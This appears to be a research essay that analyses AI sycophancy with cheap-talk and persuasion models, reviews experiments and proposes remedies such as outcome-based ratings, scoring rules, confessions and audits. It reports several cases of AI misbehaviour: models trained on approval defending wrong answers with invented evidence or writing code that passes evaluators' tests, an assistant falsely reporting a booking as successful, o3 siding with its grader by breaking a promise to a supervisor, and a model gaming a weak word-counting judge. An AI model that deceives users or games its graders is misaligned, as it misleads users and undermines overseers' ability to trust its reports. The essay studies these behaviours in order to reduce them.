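Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants were used to the ordinary level of flattery and corrected for it, but not for the extra flattery. The results fit that account but don't prove it, because in the model users who correct for nothing also converge, as long as the slant is less than half the gap between them. If the slant is proportional to how far supportive considerations exceed an even split, users who took every message at face value and gave it a weight of 0.35 would produce the same two figures as users who corrected for ordinary flattery and gave the message a weight of 0.21.

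The best evidence for correction is that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than others. But people choose how often to use AI tools, and the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they paid more attention. A cleaner test would be to tell a random half of participants beforehand how one-sided the chatbot's arguments tend to be. If people already correct for flattery, this information should change their decisions very little.

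The results probably differ from those of the number puzzle more because of what the chatbots left out than because of how well people discount. Even with the baseline chatbot, 38% of the considerations it raised supported the other side, whereas the confirming chatbot in the puzzle gave users nothing that could show they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts, and flattering language mattered less than one-sided content.

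### Whether users prefer flattery

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been and whether they wanted the same chatbot again. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although this difference was only marginally significant.

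In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which online commenters had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

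Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic adviser more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use it again. After those conversations, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than people who had talked to the critical chatbot.

The two sets of results are compatible because they compare different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues matched their sycophantic chatbot to leading commercial systems and compared it with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann used a baseline at about the commercial level and compared it with stronger flattery. People may prefer ordinary flattery to criticism without wanting more of it. If so, training on approval would push an assistant's flattery up to roughly the level users now encounter, but would not reward going further.

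The topics also differ, and it is more painful to be told that you behaved badly towards a friend than that you should save more of a small bonus. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann gave a small share of participants the chatbot they had chosen, so the choice had consequences.

Cheng and colleagues had no control group without advice, so their experiments can't show whether the sycophantic replies made people more self-righteous or the critical ones made them less so. They considered using a neutral reply for comparison but found that people often took neutrality as approval. Unravelling depends on the opposite reaction, in which people suspect that a sender who withholds a judgment is hiding bad news.

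Their participants also seem to have discounted very little. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the more objective people considered their adviser, the more its flattery affected them. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much, so a general distrust of AI evidently didn't lead them to correct for its slant.

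### Users who want different things

So far, every user has wanted to know the truth, even if she hoped for good news. In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) add a second type, the validation-seeker, who wants to hear a belief confirmed. Growth-seekers want to test the belief, but both types might start with the same sentence, such as "I think my neighbor is watching me". A sycophantic assistant gives both the same reassurance. Beaumaster and Schrater describe this as a pooling equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, meaning one in which different types send the same message.

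Beaumaster and Schrater's model only slightly resembles Crawford and Sobel's. The user is now the sender, her private information is what she wants from the conversation, and the assistant is the receiver. In Crawford and Sobel's model, information is lost because the receiver would use it in a way the sender doesn't like. Beaumaster and Schrater's assistant would give the same reply even if the user told it truthfully what she wanted, because its goal is to make her keep her current opinion, whichever type she is.

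If the assistant instead tried to please each type, users could simply tell it what they want. Growth-seekers would ask for criticism and validation-seekers for support, and neither would gain by lying. Such cheap talk stops being credible when the assistant wants to protect validation-seekers from themselves, because they then have a reason to pose as growth-seekers.

Beaumaster and Schrater propose using friction, meaning resistance that requires mental effort from the user, to separate growth-seekers from validation-seekers. They assume that friction of strength F reduces a growth-seeker's utility by 0.2F and a validation-seeker's by 0.8F, and that both types gain v from the conversation. Growth-seekers will put up with the friction if v > 0.2F, and validation-seekers will resist it if v < 0.8F. The two types therefore behave differently when F is between 1.25v and 5v.

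This is costly signalling, in which an action reveals someone's type because it is less burdensome for some people than for others. It could work if the burdens do differ in this way, but Beaumaster and Schrater assume them and don't measure them. With their friction of 0.3, v, the value of the conversation to the user, has to be between 0.06 and 0.24. A validation-seeker who valued the conversation more than that would put up with the friction, and one who valued it less might switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

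Their simulations build on the model of Chandra and colleagues, with an assistant that is sycophantic 90% of the time. Without friction, 53.6% of simulated users became more than 90% sure of the suspicion. When friction was applied whenever a user's confidence rose quickly, the share fell to 16.6%. A further method, which saves the user's earlier beliefs and restores them if she resists, reduced it to 9.0%.

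These figures are weak evidence of what a real assistant could achieve, because the friction acts directly on the simulated user's probabilities. It moves them 30% of the way back to even odds, and the additional method replaces them with older ones. A real assistant would have to find words that had the same effect on a person's beliefs, and the simulation leaves out that step.

The difference between the types is also largely built into the program, which makes validation-seekers undo 60% of any friction. At that setting, validation-seekers spiralled in 38.7% of conversations and growth-seekers in 0.8%. When Beaumaster and Schrater lowered the share to 30%, the rates were 11.2% and 6.1%. The growth-seekers' rate also fell abruptly, from 5.8% to 0.8%, when the share rose from 50% to 60%, even though that setting isn't used in updating growth-seekers' beliefs.

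In a final test, the researchers replaced the simulated assistant with GPT-4o, which they instructed to be highly sycophantic, but kept the simulated users. About 40% of GPT-4o's replies neither supported nor contradicted the user, and the results depend on how the researchers counted these neutral replies.

| Treatment | Users who spiralled if unclear replies count as support | If unclear replies count as contradiction |
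|---|---|---|
| No friction | 100% | 55.8% |
| Friction | 47% | 0% |
| Restoring earlier beliefs | 16.5% | 37% |

Both remedies helped under either count, but which one helped more depended on the count. Even in the 16.5% case, the average user ended the conversation 82% sure of the suspicion, just below the 90% threshold for a spiral. Without the instructions to be sycophantic, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals.

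## Do trained models behave like strategic senders?

GPT-4o drew Beaumaster and Schrater's simulated users into spirals only when it was instructed to flatter. A model following such an instruction may behave quite differently from one that was rewarded for flattery in training, so two kinds of experiment should be considered separately. In the first, researchers describe a payoff in the prompt and observe how the model responds. In the second, the payoff is a training reward, which changes the model whether or not any prompt mentions it. The second kind is better evidence about assistants trained on approval, but the first is easier to control.

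### Models told about a bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1, an upward bias b and the sender's own aim, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the main prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests.

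To measure how much a message revealed, they divided the possible states into 20 equal bands and calculated what share of a reader's uncertainty about the band the message could remove. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Information revealed by the models | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Sender's loss (median) | Sender's loss in that equilibrium |
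|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at the largest bias they still revealed 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Stressing payoffs rather than honesty in the prompt made hardly any difference.

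The typical message was the state plus the bias, b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. If a script will tidy 40% of the user's records and b is 0.12, such a sender reports 52%. A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact figure. This pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium, because once users subtract 12 points, the sender would do better to add 24.

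If the receiver takes numbers literally, the sender's best message adds b to the true value, because she then chooses the action that is best for the sender. Even the receiver would do better than in equilibrium: when b is 0.12, her loss would be b², or about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium.

### Why vagueness would not have paid

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

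The successful models may have remembered the formula from their training data. As a check, the researchers also asked the models for partitions with a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored that number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, so GPT-5.5 may only have been building a partition of whatever size the prompt requested.

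Without the hint, no model used the intervals, and none would have gained by doing so. The researchers fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to each model's messages after collecting them. It learned whatever code the model had used, so a constant exaggeration did not affect its estimates. The sender's loss against such a receiver is b² plus the receiver's own loss, so full revelation is the sender's best policy. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons.

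The experiment scored each model as if it had committed to a policy that the receiver knew. In this game, a committed sender should reveal everything, however large its bias, and the models came close. Their success doesn't show that they reasoned strategically. They never saw how the receiver responded, and a model would have sent the same messages by just writing down the number she should choose to maximize the sender's payoff.

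The fitted receiver also produced a serious error, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues found and corrected. Their original procedure took the first number in each message and fitted a single line relating those numbers to the state. That worked for bare numbers, but once the models began to name intervals, the procedure recorded "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and put both on the same scale.

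When b was 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the procedure gave it an information score of only 0.17. Reading numbers, intervals and labels separately raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The results in the table don't depend on this correction, because the messages behind them were almost all bare numbers. The researchers also checked the text of the messages without a fitted receiver.

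Any test for babbling could be wrong in the same way, because a low score may mean either that the messages carry no information or that the chosen reader can't extract the information they carry. Another version of the receiver, which compared messages only by a general numerical representation of their meaning, mistook nearly full revelation for near-babbling.

### People in the same game

Human senders also reveal more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. Senders conveyed less information when their interests diverged from the receivers', and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders' messages were consistently more informative than in that equilibrium.

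*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. There is little or no evidence that people divide the states into intervals. They tend to exaggerate by reporting the state plus some amount, so receivers can infer more than the theory predicts.

Language models told about a bias therefore make much the same apparent mistake as people. They also seem to reveal more than people do. Cai and Wang's participants earned roughly the equilibrium payoffs, while the models' losses were at most a third of the equilibrium loss. Part of that difference comes from the fitted receiver, which corrects for a constant exaggeration better than a person would.

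### Prompts that imitate commitment

A prompt can also get a model to talk as if it were bound to a policy. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to describe their own honesty while persuading. A car seller, for example, might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie if the car were bad. The seller then praises the car and explains why buying is still the better bet. Using this method with explicit calculations, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded other language models in 98% of cases, compared with 58% using a simple prompt.

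In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver can rely on the announced rule. Here nothing binds the seller to that rule, and a seller who lied about every bad car could announce the same 80%. The announcement is cheap talk about commitment, so a rational buyer has no reason to believe it. The high acceptance rates suggest that the receiving models treated it as true. The earlier *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by writing the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt, but then the experimenter supplies the commitment.

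Another weakness of prompted experiments is that a capable model may recognise the stated payoffs as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives selected examples. In one, a model decided to follow users' preferences because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5, which also took part in the cheap-talk experiment, treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and sided with the users. A model's honesty in such an experiment may therefore reflect what it expects testers to want.

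### Learners trained inside the game

Condorelli and Furlan's two simple learners started with random estimates, so everything they came to communicate resulted from the payoffs, not from recognising a test or recalling a textbook. The state took six values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart. With this spacing, full revelation is an equilibrium for biases up to about 0.1, and above 0.3 the only equilibrium is babbling.

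Between those levels, the learners settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one, tending toward the second when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. At smaller biases they fell further short. They revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero, and by a bias of about 0.05 they had already moved to an equilibrium that is the most informative available only when the bias exceeds 0.1. They came closer to the most informative equilibrium when they experimented for longer.

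Condorelli and Furlan's learners conveyed about as much as equilibrium allows or somewhat less, while people and prompted language models convey more. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that their learners resemble people, and cite Cai and Wang among experiments in which people slightly under-communicate, but Cai and Wang found that people over-communicate.

In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if she had ignored every message, and the sender did better. That can't happen in equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from.

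How fast the receiver learns also matters. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the receiver always knew the sender's current policy, so she could follow a sender that never settled. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, that sender grouped the highest states together and reported the lower ones almost separately. It kept switching each low state to a message it had been using for a higher one.

Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who adapts slowly would learn less. The sender would keep adjusting to behaviour that had already changed, and communication might collapse into babbling. They didn't test this case, which is probably the closest to an assistant whose users discover its habits gradually.

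They also explain why this kind of training can't produce Bayesian persuasion. The sender experiments by occasionally sending a different message in one state. The receiver can't tell an experiment from an ordinary message, so she responds as usual. The sender therefore never learns how much trust it would lose if it changed its policy openly. The sender also ignores how a change in one state affects its payoffs in the others.

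### A language model trained to persuade

Cheng and You moved from tables to language models. They trained a sender, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to make another model, the receiver, agree with claims taken from collections of debates and arguments. The receiver gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's reward rose with that position, whether or not the claim was true. The receiver didn't learn during training.

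The table shows how many points, on average, the sender moved each receiver. Training used only the Llama receiver, and these figures are for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Receiver | One message, before training | One message, after training | Three rounds, before training | Three rounds, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
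| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training made the small model more persuasive, even to receivers it hadn't trained with, but the gains were modest. Without this training, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the Llama receiver by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The choice of receiver also affected persuasion more than the training did.

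Cheng and You see the improvement as evidence that the model learned principles of information design, since its messages came to include more information and were more carefully calibrated. The reward can't establish this, because it depended only on the receiver's final position. The claims also had no recorded right answers, so an observer can't tell whether training made the messages more or less informative about the truth.

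The size of the shifts suggests that the receivers were not the rational readers that the theory assumes. Persuasion can't raise the average belief of a receiver who has a correct prior and understands the sender. It can still raise her average position, because rounding to a seven-point scale creates small thresholds, but by no more than one point if her position is the point nearest her belief. The Mistral receiver moved by more than one point even before the sender was trained. Either its initial belief in the claims must have been too low, or it must have given one-sided arguments too much weight. The second seems more likely.

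### Models trained on people's approval

The experiments most relevant to assistants reward a model for winning an evaluator's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provided early evidence that such training can raise approval without raising accuracy. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages or attempts at programming tasks. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

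The trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In the programming tasks, they wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. If an assistant can learn through training what a user is likely to check, evidence that she can check herself protects her less than the disclosure models predict.

In one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, an assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. This fits the sender-receiver model closely, because the assistant had access to the booking's outcome and users rated the assistant before they found out. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

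Later work supports the idea that the timing of ratings is part of the problem. *RLHS* tested simulated assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Assistants trained on ratings given after people had seen a simulated outcome served users better than those trained on immediate ratings.

These results fit the approval payoff R(q). They don't show that the models reached an equilibrium, because the people judging the answers had little chance to learn how the trained model tended to behave. If they had known how often it defended wrong answers, they would presumably have accepted fewer of them. The results also don't show that approval training accounts for most of the sycophancy in current assistants, and Yang and colleagues' tests of small open models give reason to doubt that it does.

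### Siding with the grader

Training on a reward can make rewarded answers more common, as it did for the table learners, or it can lead the model to represent what its grader wants and choose its answers accordingly. A model of the second kind would change its behaviour as soon as its beliefs about the grader changed, without any new rewards.

Højmark and colleagues tested for this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took four versions saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of code and users another, while a second copy read the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preferences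 they followed.

The documents described only what each party liked and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents also said that the grader and users disagreed, so a model that adopted the grader's taste couldn't be doing so because it assumed users shared it.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, behaviour changed much less over the training run. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

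Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise after reading the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
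| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar change. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points on short programming tasks.

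This is the best evidence that a trained language model can respond to incentives as game theorists describe, by choosing the response it expects to earn the most reward. But it comes from a single training run, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, and the model overrode the wishes of users, among others. A model that seeks its grader's approval will flatter a user only where it believes her approval determines the score. If it believes the grader checks facts, the same tendency should make it more accurate. Such an assistant might answer reliably when a question resembles a checked training task but flatter the user when it resembles a rated conversation.

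### An experiment nobody has reported

In an equilibrium, both sides have adapted to each other, but experiments with approval training keep readers' habits more or less fixed. They therefore show the direction in which the reward changes a language model's behavior, but not how the model will behave once readers have adapted. Condorelli and Furlan's simulations let both sides adapt, but their senders were simple lookup tables covering a few states, not language models.

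The missing experiment would train a language model on the approval of receivers who learn its habits, using questions with known answers. Researchers could use the script example by collecting sound and unsound scripts, showing the assistant which are which, and simulating doubtful users (p = 0.3) who rate by threshold approval. The models in the earlier sections make clearly different predictions for this setup.

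| How the simulated users behave | What the assistant should learn to do | Approval | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always trust the word "sound" | Call every plan sound | 100% | 30% |
| They learn the current policy before each round of training | Give verdicts that don't help them decide, or keep changing its policy | About 0%, if it settles | About 70%, if it settles |
| They learn each finished policy, and the developer keeps the one with the most approval | Call all sound plans and 3/7 of unsound plans sound | 60% | 70% |
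| They learn the current policy, and the assistant can attach proof that a plan is sound | Prove every sound plan | 30% | 100% |

This test requires doubtful users. With confident users (p = 0.7), the first three rows would be indistinguishable, since all would give 100% approval and 70% correct decisions. Including users who learn at intermediate speeds would test Calvano and colleagues' conjecture about slow receivers.

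Researchers could then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the finished assistant. One copy would read documents reporting that users have become suspicious of praise, and another would read that users trust it. If the two copies gave different verdicts on the same scripts without further training, the assistant would be choosing its answers based on how it expects users to react. If the verdicts were the same, but retraining on suspicious users did change them, the game would describe how training shapes the assistant's answers rather than how the assistant chooses them.

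## Binding one assistant to informative answers

An assistant rewarded for immediate approval has no incentive to tell a user who hopes her script works that it will delete half her records. Developers can change the reward, or keep it and give users grounds to trust the assistant's policy. A stranger option is to garble the assistant's messages before they reach the user.

### Waiting for the outcome

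Suppose the assistant knows that a script is unsound. If it says so, the user drops her plan and the assistant earns 0. If it calls the script sound and she believes it, she goes ahead. That earns 1 if she rates the answer at once, and costs c if she rates it after losing her records. Let λ now stand for the probability that the rating comes after the outcome. On average, the false answer earns

(1 − λ) − λ × c = 1 − λ(1 + c).

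Telling the truth earns the assistant at least as much reward as lying if λ is at least 1/(1 + c). If a bad outcome lowers the reward by as much as a thumbs-up raises it (c = 1), at least half of the ratings must come late. If it lowers the reward by four times as much, at least a fifth must. A sound script earns 1 whether she rates it early or late, so the assistant has no reason to disparage one.

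The effect is abrupt. Below the threshold, in either state the assistant does best if the user goes ahead, so it sends whichever message encourages her more, and its verdict doesn't help her. At the threshold, full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Babbling remains an equilibrium however high λ is, as in any cheap-talk game. The babbling equilibrium may not matter much if the assistant is already informative when training starts, since users then have a reason to listen.

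The problem is harder when the assistant is unsure, as it often is. If it believes a script is sound with probability x, recommending the script earns it 1 − (1 − x) × λ(1 + c) on average. The assistant therefore recommends the script when x is above 1 − 1/[λ(1 + c)], whereas the user would want to go ahead whenever x is above 1/2. These thresholds match only if λ(1 + c) = 2. The table shows the case c = 4.

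| Share of ratings that come late | The assistant recommends scripts with a chance of being sound above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

When 20% of ratings come late, the assistant recommends any script that has some chance of working, but when all ratings come late, it warns users against scripts that would probably have worked.

Real outcomes can be harmful and slow to arrive, so *RLHS* proposes simulating them. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and how that would turn out, and the rater sees the prediction before judging the answer. The simulator can forecast the outcome without seeing what the assistant said, so the assistant can't raise its reward by making the forecast more favorable.

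Training used simulated raters, but 200 people then tried the resulting chatbots. Participants had to buy an item with a particular feature and could learn about the items only by asking the chatbot.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
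| Average benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. People who bought nothing received no further information, so when they rated the chatbot later, they couldn't mark it down for putting them off a good purchase.

A simulator's mistakes matter even if the assistant can't influence them. If the simulator never detects that a certain command deletes records, the assistant earns 1 every time it says a script with that command is sound, and training will reinforce that answer.

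### Scoring the answer itself

A developer who knows which scripts are sound can check the assistant's verdicts directly. Suppose training deducts k from the reward for every false verdict, including those that users ignore. An assistant that nobody listens to then does best by telling the truth, which gives users a reason to listen, so the equilibrium in which they ignore everything it says disappears. The assistant may still call every script sound if approval adds more than k to its reward.

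How much a moderate penalty achieves depends on the rating scale.

| Penalty for a false verdict | Correct decisions: graded approval, doubtful user | Graded approval, confident user | Threshold approval, either user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 92.5% | 82.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under graded approval, each additional false "sound" lowers the rating the assistant gets for saying "sound". It stops flattering the doubtful user when her posterior after hearing "sound" has fallen to k. With a penalty of k = 0.8, for example, out of every 100 plans it calls 30 sound ones and 7.5 unsound ones "sound". Under threshold approval, the assistant keeps flattering her until her posterior falls to 1/2, so a penalty below 1 doesn't improve her decisions.

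*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) analyses a sender who wants to seem better than he is but whose payoff falls when he misrepresents what he knows. He almost always claims more than he would if the receiver already knew the truth. Lying costs should therefore make an assistant's answers more informative without making them literally accurate, and a user who takes them at face value will still be too optimistic.

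A plain verdict also hides how sure the assistant is. Developers can instead ask for the probability r that the plan is sound and score it against the outcome y, which is 1 if the plan was sound and 0 if it wasn't:

score = 1 − (r − y)².

If the assistant's estimate is x and it reports r, its expected score is 1 − x(1 − x) − (r − x)², which is highest when it reports its actual estimate (r = x). Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

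Adding approval to the score makes the assistant exaggerate again. If the user takes the number literally and her rating adds w × r to the reward, the best report rises from x to x + w/2. With w = 0.2, the assistant says 80% when its estimate is 70%, and 100% for any estimate above 90%. The upward bias of w/2 is the same as in the cheap-talk example, but exaggeration now lowers the score even when users see through it.

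Scoring also requires an outcome, and nobody learns how a dropped plan would have turned out. Suppose the user goes ahead whenever the stated probability is at least 50%, and the assistant scores zero for a dropped plan. An assistant that assigns a script a 30% chance of working can say 50% instead, so that the user runs it and the assistant scores 0.75.

The developer can fix this by also rewarding every dropped plan with 0.75. A report of exactly 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens, so the assistant no longer gains by inflating its report on a bad plan to 50%, while an honest report on a good plan earns at least 0.75 on average. However, every report below 50% still earns the same reward, so the assistant has no incentive to distinguish a hopeless script from one that nearly works.

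### A report that earns reward only for honesty

Sometimes the developer can't easily check an answer but could if the assistant pointed out the fault. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has developed for such cases. After answering, the model writes a second output, a confession, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did it. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. The confession doesn't change the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

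A model could also try to fool the judge of its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. If the judge accepts false denials half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that has cheated on a test can show exactly how it did so, and verifying one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

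A test of this used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths. It learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose during training and eventually approached 100%.

The confession is a second message, which the model sends to a different receiver for a different payoff. The payoffs are no longer separate if the user reads the confession before she rates the answer, because admitting to flattery then loses the thumbs-up. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and 50% of false denials, and the model earns h for either one if it is accepted. When the two rewards are separate, honesty earns more than denial for any positive h. When confessing also loses a thumbs-up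 worth 1, h must be at least 1/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.5 for honesty to earn as much as denial. A developer can still show confessions to users, but should be wary of training on the ratings those users give.

Confessions have other limits. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. An assistant that misread the command that deletes records, for example, would have no deliberate misbehavior to confess. A model may also answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem the form doesn't cover. Even a perfect confession comes after the answer, so it helps the user only if she sees it before she runs the script.

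### Adding noise

An unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. Suppose the user asks what share of her records the script will tidy, and the assistant wants her to rely on the script by b = 1/4 more than she should. In ordinary cheap talk, only babbling is possible at this level of bias, so the answer tells her nothing and her expected loss is 0.083.

Now suppose the app replaces one message in ten with random text. The assistant has one exact code word for "high", which random text almost never matches, and the user reads anything else as "low". There is an equilibrium in which the assistant sends the code word whenever the share is above 1/6:

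- After the code word, she knows that the share is between 1/6 and 1, so she chooses the midpoint, 7/12.
- After anything else, either the share is below 1/6 (probability 1/6, average share 1/12) or the app has scrambled a "high" (probability 1/12, average share 7/12). Her best estimate is 1/4.
- When the share is exactly 1/6, the assistant's ideal choice for her is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. That is halfway between 1/4 and 7/12, so it is indifferent between the two messages.

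Her expected loss falls to 0.0625, a quarter less than under babbling. The noise helps because it raises the number she chooses after hearing "low". Without it, she would choose 1/12 after hearing "low", and an assistant that saw a share just under 1/6 would say "high" instead.

In *Noisy Talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) prove that a small enough amount of noise can improve welfare in this example at almost every level of bias. They also show, in the discussion-paper version, that the best level of noise does as well as any communication device could. One such device is a mediator, which here might be a program that receives the assistant's report and gives the user a recommendation using a published, partly random rule. Maria Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that no mediator can reduce the user's loss below b(1 − b)/3. When b is 1/4, this bound is 0.0625, which equals the loss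 in the noisy equilibrium above.

The benefit can also be negligible. With b = 0.12, the limit is 0.0352, and the two-interval equilibrium already comes within 0.0001 of it.

Noise can't help the user in the script example if the assistant is rewarded only for a thumbs-up. As in ordinary cheap talk, sound and unsound plans must then be equally likely to win approval, so under threshold approval the user is right at most 70% of the time. By the same argument, a mediator can't help if it knows only what the assistant reports.

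### Publishing the policy

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a policy beforehand, tells the receiver truthfully what it is, and then follows it. Fixing the model version secures the first and third parts, but someone still has to tell users truthfully what the policy is.

Some companies publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people practise and rules out even white lies. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should avoid flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. These documents state aims, but a user also needs to know how often the assistant calls a faulty script sound, and neither document gives that frequency.

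An outside auditor with a collection of unsound scripts can measure how often the assistant calls them sound. Frequent flattery is easy to detect. If the assistant calls 3/7 of unsound scripts sound, an auditor who submits 20 should see about nine false verdicts. Certifying near-perfect honesty takes a larger sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to submit about 300 unsound scripts and get no false verdicts. The result applies only until the company changes the model, so audits are most useful for fixed versions.

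An announcement that nobody checks may be worse than no announcement. The persuaders in the experiment by He and colleagues won more agreement by stating how honest they were, although nothing forced them to be as honest as they said.

Large customers could bargain for a better policy as well as read audits. Lin and colleagues point out that the receiver can always ignore the sender, which gives her some bargaining power if the sender can't impose a policy on her. When the assistant calls 3/7 of unsound plans sound, a doubtful user loses nothing by ignoring it, but the company's approval drops from 60% to zero. An employer that buys the assistant for thousands of doubtful staff could therefore insist that it call at most one unsound plan in five sound. Its staff would then judge plans correctly 86% of the time, and the company would still get 44% approval. A single user has the same reason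 to complain but much less leverage.

### A policy that binds only some of the time

No company can guarantee that its assistant always follows the published policy. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender whose official policy produces the message with probability χ. Otherwise, the sender secretly chooses whatever message suits her best.

In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, no investment (0) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and a small investment (1) otherwise.

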